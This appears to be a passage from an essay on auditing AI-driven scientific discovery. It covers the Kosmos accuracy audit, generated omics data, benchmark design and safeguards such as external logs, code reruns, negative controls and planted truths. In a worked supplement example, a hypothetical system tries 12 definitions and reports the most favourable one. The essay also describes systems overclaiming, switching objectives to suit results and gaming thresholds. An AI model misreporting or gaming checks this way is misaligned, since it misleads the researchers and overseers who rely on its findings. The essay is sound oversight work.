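One of the few direct audits of an automated science system's conclusions concerns Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. It works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers, and writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing those papers or that code. The published percentages imply these counts:

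| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate when it interpreted its results, which is where a claim is most likely to go beyond the data. The evaluation included only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The evaluators also noticed that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

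The audit probably understates the problem of unidentified causes. Scientists could mark an analysis as supported if they reproduced it, and a confounded correlation can be reproduced too. They also had to give each statement they judged a final label of "supported" or "refuted", even if the data could not settle it.

One of the reports contains such a claim. Kosmos analysed data from the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled in a way that protects against brain injury. It found higher levels of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, in the cooled mice. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle them from broken-down ones. Kosmos found no strong correlation between the nucleotides and the raw materials for making new ones, so it ruled out new production and concluded that recycling had increased. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance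 was present, which does not show how fast cells were making or recycling nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing new production from recycling would require measurements over time.

### When a model generates the evidence

The measurements in the Kosmos example were at least real. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) warns about research that uses data made by generative models. Omics experiments measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once, and researchers hope that generated data could save money and spare animals. But many outputs are compatible with what a model has learned, and the model fills in the remaining details. Even an expert may be unable to tell an invented molecular profile from a real but unusual one.

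The risk depends on how researchers use the output. If a model suggests a drug candidate, a laboratory will test it, and a bad suggestion wastes time and money. If generated values replace measurements, an invented pattern becomes part of the evidence. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) reports Burger's view that the usual danger is the subtler one that a model may distort real data somewhere in a long chain of processing. The distortion could create a false effect or hide a real one.

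A generator of artificial data can make a chance correlation look like a real effect just by reproducing it. Suppose the activity of two unrelated genes happens to have a correlation of 0.15 in a sample of 100 patients. That is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a careful analyst would ignore it. A generator trained on the sample could reproduce the correlation in 9,900 artificial patients. An analysis that treated all 10,000 patients as real would put the correlation 15 standard errors from zero.

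Burger thinks generated data are safer as a baseline, such as artificial healthy patients to compare with sick ones, because hallucinations should make the baseline more varied. Researchers would then miss real effects more often than they reported false ones. This is right only if the errors do add variety. Suppose a measurement in healthy people has a standard deviation of 1, and researchers call a value abnormal if it lies outside the middle 95% of the baseline. If the generated values have a standard deviation of 1.3, only about 1% of healthy people will look abnormal, but if it is 0.7, about 17% will.

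Burger's article argues that generated data carry risks, but does not measure how often they have produced false findings. Predictive tests may not reveal the problem. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* found that hallucinations can be very common in synthetic health records, but in most cases did not affect how well models trained on the records predicted outcomes. *From descriptive to generative*, which covers methods for mapping gene activity across tissue, recommends independent validation before interpreting a generated signal as a biological discovery. Confidence scores can also help. According to Öz, AlphaFold 3's developers reported that it predicts false structure in disordered parts of proteins, but often gives those parts low scores.

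### Testing whether a system knows its limits

Most benchmarks reward one right answer, so a system usually scores higher by guessing than by reporting that it cannot tell. McCormick proposes a benchmark that tests whether a system recognizes the limits of what it can infer. Each task would include data, a question about the mechanism, the full set of answers compatible with the stated assumptions, and at least one test that would narrow that set. A system would earn credit for covering the set, separating incompatible explanations, stating the assumptions behind each, and proposing a good test. It should give a single answer only when the data and assumptions determine one.

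Tasks should come in pairs, so that neither constant confidence nor constant caution pays. Take the medical records that, by Manski's method, limit a treatment's effect to between −0.35 and 0.65. One version of the task would explain that doctors chose whom to treat, and the other that a coin decided, which makes the answer 0.30. The score could charge a system for any part of the correct range that it leaves out and for any width that it adds:

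| Answer | Penalty if doctors chose | Penalty if a coin decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.35 to 0.65 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Each version should also come with several numbers of patients. As the number grows, a system should become more certain of where the ends of the range are, but it should narrow the range only if a coin flip decided the treatment. Some tasks should include generated records, to check whether the system counts them as extra evidence. Others should let the system run the test it proposed, to check whether it then narrows its answer. The benchmark's designers would need to vary how they reveal who chose the treatment, or a system could learn to hedge whenever the word "doctors" appears.

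Designers can calculate the correct range for tasks like these, but real research questions have no known answers to check against. The closest substitute is a set of observational studies whose questions randomized trials later answered. The system would receive only the observational data, and the trials would have to be newer than its training data. Its ranges should contain the trial results about as often as their stated confidence level implies, without being so wide that they would contain almost any plausible result.

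## Safeguards, and which objective suits which stage of research

None of the five objectives works well for a whole research project, but each suits part of one:

| Stage | Objective that suits it | Why it isn't enough for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | Surprise | A surprising correlation may be confounded |
| Choosing which theory to develop | Simplicity and scope | An elegant theory may be false |
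| Choosing the next experiment | Expected information gain, with some tests where all the hypotheses agree | It covers only the hypotheses on the list |
| Forecasting under familiar conditions | Predictive fit on new data | Good forecasts can come from the wrong mechanism |
| Claiming a cause | Identification, followed by a severe test | A cause in one population may act differently in another |

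A system that can choose among several objectives could switch between them to suit its results. For instance, it might use a good forecasting score to support a causal claim. To prevent that, the system should declare what kind of question it is answering before it sees any results.

### Four kinds of question

Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and several co-authors proposed a way to classify such questions in *Nature* in 2021. Their grid, which the University of Pennsylvania summarizes on the website of Watts's lab, separates explaining from predicting, and observing from intervening. Here it is applied to a dietary supplement and a disease:

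| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change, or someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular features or effects | Describing: do people who take the supplement have less of the disease? | Explaining: does taking it lower the risk? |
| Focus on predicting outcomes | Predicting: which patients will fall ill next year? | Doing both: how many people would fall ill in a country that started giving it to everyone? |

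Hofman and co-authors call the last kind integrative modelling and say it is rare. They suggest moving towards it by testing models in new domains or alternating between explanation and prediction.

Judea Pearl has suggested that a causal model should determine which quantities to estimate, and that a black box can then estimate them. For example, someone who adjusts for age and income can use any accurate model to forecast disease within each age and income group. The forecasting model need not be interpretable, because the causal reasoning is done in the causal model.

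### A weighted sum or a threshold

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* expresses the value of a proposed test as a weighted sum:

value = α·ΔPred + β·ΔCausal + η·ΔExplanation + ρ·ΔNovelty + ζ·ΔInfo − λ·Cost − κ·Risk

Each Δ is one kind of expected gain, and the other Greek letters are weights. This is a sensible way to choose between tests because a laboratory has to trade information against money.

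A weighted sum is much less suitable for deciding what to claim. The same paper also proposes a score for hypotheses, which subtracts a penalty for claiming more than the evidence supports. Leaving out several terms, it is

score = α·ln[ P(test data | h) / P(test data | h₀) ] + γ·(causal scope) − ν·(overclaim)

where h is the hypothesis and h₀ is a baseline. Suppose that 20% of people take the supplement, and that the disease affects 6% of them and 9% of everyone else. A model that knows who takes it will beat one that predicts 8.4% for everybody, and the logarithm grows by about 1 for every 1,000 test records. The penalty does not grow. If α is 1 and the penalty for calling this correlation a cause is 50, the false causal claim scores about 50 with 100,000 test records. A randomized trial with 6,000 people, half of them taking the supplement, and the same gap would earn only about 10 from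 its predictions. Unless the trial gets more than 40 points of credit for causal scope, the system will rank the unsupported claim first.

Dividing by the number of records would stop that growth, but some other gain could still outweigh the penalty. A threshold does not allow this trade. The paper's main rule is that evidence licenses a claim only if it covers everything the claim requires. The requirements may include a direct test, independence from the system that made the claim, replication and causal identification. If one is not met, the system has to collect the missing evidence or weaken the claim until the evidence covers it.

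The paper applies the rule to A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that many people credited with discovering 43 new materials. In light of a published correction, the paper describes A-Lab as having made a set of target compounds that met stated criteria. Calling them new would also require correctly identifying their crystal structures, searching existing databases and getting an independent review.

The paper also ranks claims from L0, a bare hypothesis, to L6, a practical application. I would not follow the levels in order, because independent replication is L3 and a causal mechanism is L4, yet replicating a confounded correlation, even a thousand times, brings it no closer to being causal.

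Thresholds also have faults, because someone has to set them and a system may learn to clear them by the smallest margin. The paper's only numerical support is a simulation with invented parameters, so it doesn't show that licensing improves real research. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice matters. In that study, a language model scored claims from five research agents on 40 datasets. It gave each claim one score from 1 to 5 for how well the analysis supported it and another for how much it added to a first look at the data. A claim counted as high-quality only if it scored at least 4 on both.

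| Agent | Average support | Average value | Sum | High-quality claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 6.85 | 24.5% |
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 6.69 | 12.3% |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 | 20.8% |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 6.29 | 9.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 6.22 | 4.6% |

The plain agent has a higher summed score than SAGA, but SAGA produced high-quality claims at a much higher rate. The plain agent's claims were safe and shallow, and their high support scores offset their low value scores. "Support" means that the analysis backs the claim as worded, a weaker standard than identification.

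### A report that claims too much

Suppose a system searches the health records of 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom take the supplement. Over five years, 6% of them develop the disease, compared with 9% of the others. The system writes:

> Taking the supplement prevents a third of cases of the disease (3.0 fewer cases per 100 people, 95% interval 2.6 to 3.4).

The simplest safeguard is to label each claim as descriptive, predictive or causal, as Hofman and co-authors recommend. This makes it harder for an abstract to present a correlation found in the analysis as a cause. A causal label should also state where the causal information comes from. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists nearly always test causal hypotheses by fitting models of association to observational data, and rely on theory to justify the causal interpretation. The supplement finding has neither an experiment nor an established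 theory behind it, so it should be labeled "descriptive" and the word "prevents" has to be removed. Labels take almost no effort to add, but nobody has shown that they change what readers believe, and a system can choose the wrong one.

### Checking the number

The next safeguard is to log every attempt and register the final analysis in advance, which prevents a system from reporting only its most favorable result. Software outside the agent's control should keep the log. In this case, the team finds in the log that the system tried 12 definitions of "taking the supplement" and reported the one with the widest gap. The team registers a single definition, based on pharmacy purchases, and applies it to another 100,000 patients, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points.

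Registering choices before seeing the data reduced false findings in the experiments with adjusted estimates described earlier. Auditors also judged AI-written research more accurately when they had the logs and code, so Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both for AI-generated research. The main drawback of registration is that it needs fresh data, since a set of records can serve as an untouched test only once, and it does not address confounding.

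A record of hypotheses and evidence can help the agent as well as its auditors. When Chen and colleagues stopped StatefulDiscovery from saving its record between rounds, its high-quality claims fell from 64 to 24. The audited-exploration method in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* keeps a similar record and makes the agent review all of it before submitting an answer. With this method, the share of attempts containing claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, a useful but partial improvement.

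Someone else should then rerun the code. Running it in a clean environment catches reported numbers that do not match its output. Writing a second program from the description of the method can also catch errors that rerunning the first would only repeat. Here, the second program gives a different answer because the original counted anyone who ever bought the supplement as a user from the first day of the study. People who fell ill early had less time to buy it, so too many of them were counted as non-users. Counting people as users only from their first purchase narrows the gap to 2.0 points, with 7.0 cases per 100 users and 9.0 per 100 others.

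The 936-agent experiment supports this safeguard, because reviewers who ran code found faults that readers of the text missed. The safeguard takes computing time and some human attention. The second program should preferably be written by a different model, since two copies of the same model may misread the method in the same way.

### Testing the cause

The number is now probably right, but the supplement may still do nothing. A negative control is a comparison where the proposed cause should have no effect, so any difference points to bias. The team looks at traffic injuries, which a supplement could hardly prevent, and finds 1.6 per 100 users and 2.0 per 100 others. Users are 20% less likely to be injured in traffic, and they are 22% less likely to get the disease. If the same careful habits lower both risks by 20%, they account for 1.8 points of the 2.0-point difference in disease risk.

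That proportion is an assumption, since caution may affect driving more than disease. A control with different confounders from the disease could also give false reassurance. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists negative controls among the requirements for a causal claim, and McCormick counts them as useful partial evidence, but neither measures how many false claims these controls catch. Negative controls take little extra work when the records already include a suitable outcome.

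To test the system itself, the team plants known answers in a copy of the records by adding 40 imaginary supplements. Twenty do nothing, but the team assigns them mostly to wealthier patients. For the other 20, it erases some of the users' diagnoses so that the supplements appear to work. If the system calls the useless supplements protective, it is mistaking the effect of wealth for an effect of the supplements, and if it misses the others, it is too cautious. Assigning the useless supplements at random would test only whether the system mistakes chance patterns for effects, which was the limitation of POPPER's shuffled columns.

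Luo and colleagues also planted a truth, the hidden rule in the puzzle they invented, and it revealed implausibly high scores. Planting takes skilled work, though, and exposes only the faults that somebody thought to plant.

Testing in a new environment helps if the environment breaks the link between the suspected confounder and the cause. Another hospital in the same city would probably reproduce the 2.0-point gap, because the same sort of people would be buying the supplement. The team instead finds a country where the supplement is free and wealth makes no difference to who takes it. Among 10,000 users and 10,000 others there, the gap is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 fewer cases to 0.3 more. This fits the suspicion that wealth explains most of the original gap, but people there may also have a different diet, so it is not conclusive. McCormick's pea simulation and the history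 of miasma both support choosing data that can distinguish between the rival explanations, but suitable data may be hard to find.

An intervention is the strongest safeguard against a false cause, and usually the most expensive. A trial that assigned the supplement by coin flip would remove the influence of wealth, caution and anything else that nobody measured. The earlier drug example shows why such a trial is needed, since the drug's users survived far more often even though giving it to everyone would have lowered survival. The team would need about 5,800 people for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.0 to 7.0 cases per 100, and about 100,000 people to detect a fall to 8.5.

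### Stating what remains open

While the team waits for a trial, it can report bounds on the effect so that readers don't mistake a precise correlation for a precise effect. With no assumptions, the supplement's effect on its users could be anything from 93 fewer cases per 100 to 7 more, because their risk without it could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. The traffic injuries suggest that users' risk would have been about 1.8 points below other people's anyway. If that difference could be anywhere from 0 to 2.5 points, the effect is between 2.0 fewer cases per 100 and 0.5 more, before accounting for sampling error. The limit of 2.5 points is a judgment, and readers who reject it will need a wider range.

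McCormick proposes attaching a mechanism card to any claim about a mechanism. The card sets out the assumptions about how the system works, the assumptions about how the measurements relate to it, and what these assumptions identify. It must also include at least one falsifier, a result that would rule the mechanism out. The supplement's card might contain these entries:

| Entry | For the claim that the supplement prevents the disease |
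|---|---|
| Mechanism | The supplement acts on the disease itself, and stopping it would raise the risk again |
| Measurement | People take what they buy, and doctors diagnose the disease equally often in buyers and others |
| What this identifies | The gap in disease between buyers and others, but not the supplement's effect |
| Falsifier | A large trial that rules out even 0.5 fewer cases per 100 |

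The card guards against hidden assumptions. For example, its measurement entry raises the new question of whether people who buy supplements see doctors less often and so receive fewer diagnoses.

When several explanations remain, a multiplicity statement goes with the card to prevent narrative collapse. For the supplement, the explanations are that it works, that healthier people buy it, that people stop buying it when they start to feel unwell, and that buyers' illnesses are diagnosed less often. The statement should also separate conclusions that hold under every explanation from those that hold under only one. Here, only the gap in recorded diagnoses holds under all four. Cards and statements take an expert perhaps a few hours, and McCormick offers good arguments for them but no trial of either.

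Scoring prediction and mechanism separately keeps success at one from hiding failure at the other. On one set of simulated physical worlds, the method in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, while the score for the model's explanations fell from 0.539 to 0.506. The drop may be noise, but a combined score could have made the whole result look like better understanding. Supplement use may likewise be included in a risk calculator because it helps predict risk, while its score for mechanism is left blank. Separate scoring requires a second set of tests, and outside a simulator those tests usually have to be interventions.

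The report now reads:

Over five years, people who bought the supplement had 7.0 diagnoses of the disease per 100, compared with 9.0 among other people. This does not show that the supplement prevents the disease, because buyers also had fewer traffic injuries, which suggests that they differ from other people in ways that affect their health. If buyers' risk would have been 0 to 2.5 points lower even without the supplement, then its effect is between 2.0 fewer cases per 100 and 0.5 more. In a country where wealth did not affect who took the supplement, the gap was 0.5 points, which is compatible with no effect. A randomized trial could settle the question.

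The headline needs the same care. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that a paper's title can imply more than the evidence supports, even if every sentence in the paper stays within the evidence. A headline such as "Supplement linked to a third less disease" would undo most of this work.

### Objections

A laboratory should match its safeguards to the claim, because it would finish very little if it applied every safeguard to every lead. A lead needs a label and a log. A published correlation also needs someone to rerun the code, and only a claim that one thing prevents another needs something like a trial. Software can do much of the record-keeping. Zitnik and colleagues envisage scientists choosing the experiments while AI maintains a record that links each result to its hypothesis.

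Safeguards can also slow discovery by filtering out good findings. When Chen and colleagues added a step that judged each claim against its evidence, the share of high-quality claims rose from 22.4% to 26.8%, but their number fell from 62 to 38. Adding a component that chose what to investigate next raised the number to 64, so much of the loss was avoidable in that case. Delay can also harm people, because if the supplement works, some will fall ill while the trial runs who could have been protected. But the safeguards restrict what a report asserts, and people can act before it makes a causal claim. If the supplement is cheap and known to be safe, a doctor could reasonably recommend it based on the bounds.

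The most serious objection is that declarations will become a formality. A language model can fill in a mechanism card in seconds, and "we assume no unmeasured confounders" fits almost any study. Reviewers can insist on entries that could turn out to be wrong, such as a falsifier with a number and a date. They can also rely more on safeguards that an agent can't satisfy by writing well, such as external logs, planted truths and fresh data. These measures only partly answer the objection, because someone still has to read the cards and follow up on the falsifiers.

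Journals could test whether cards are worth the effort by requiring them for a random half of the AI-generated studies they receive. Readers who did not know the purpose of the experiment would say which causal claims they believed, and later trials would show which were true. If the cards did not help readers tell true claims from false ones, journals should drop them and put the effort into replication.
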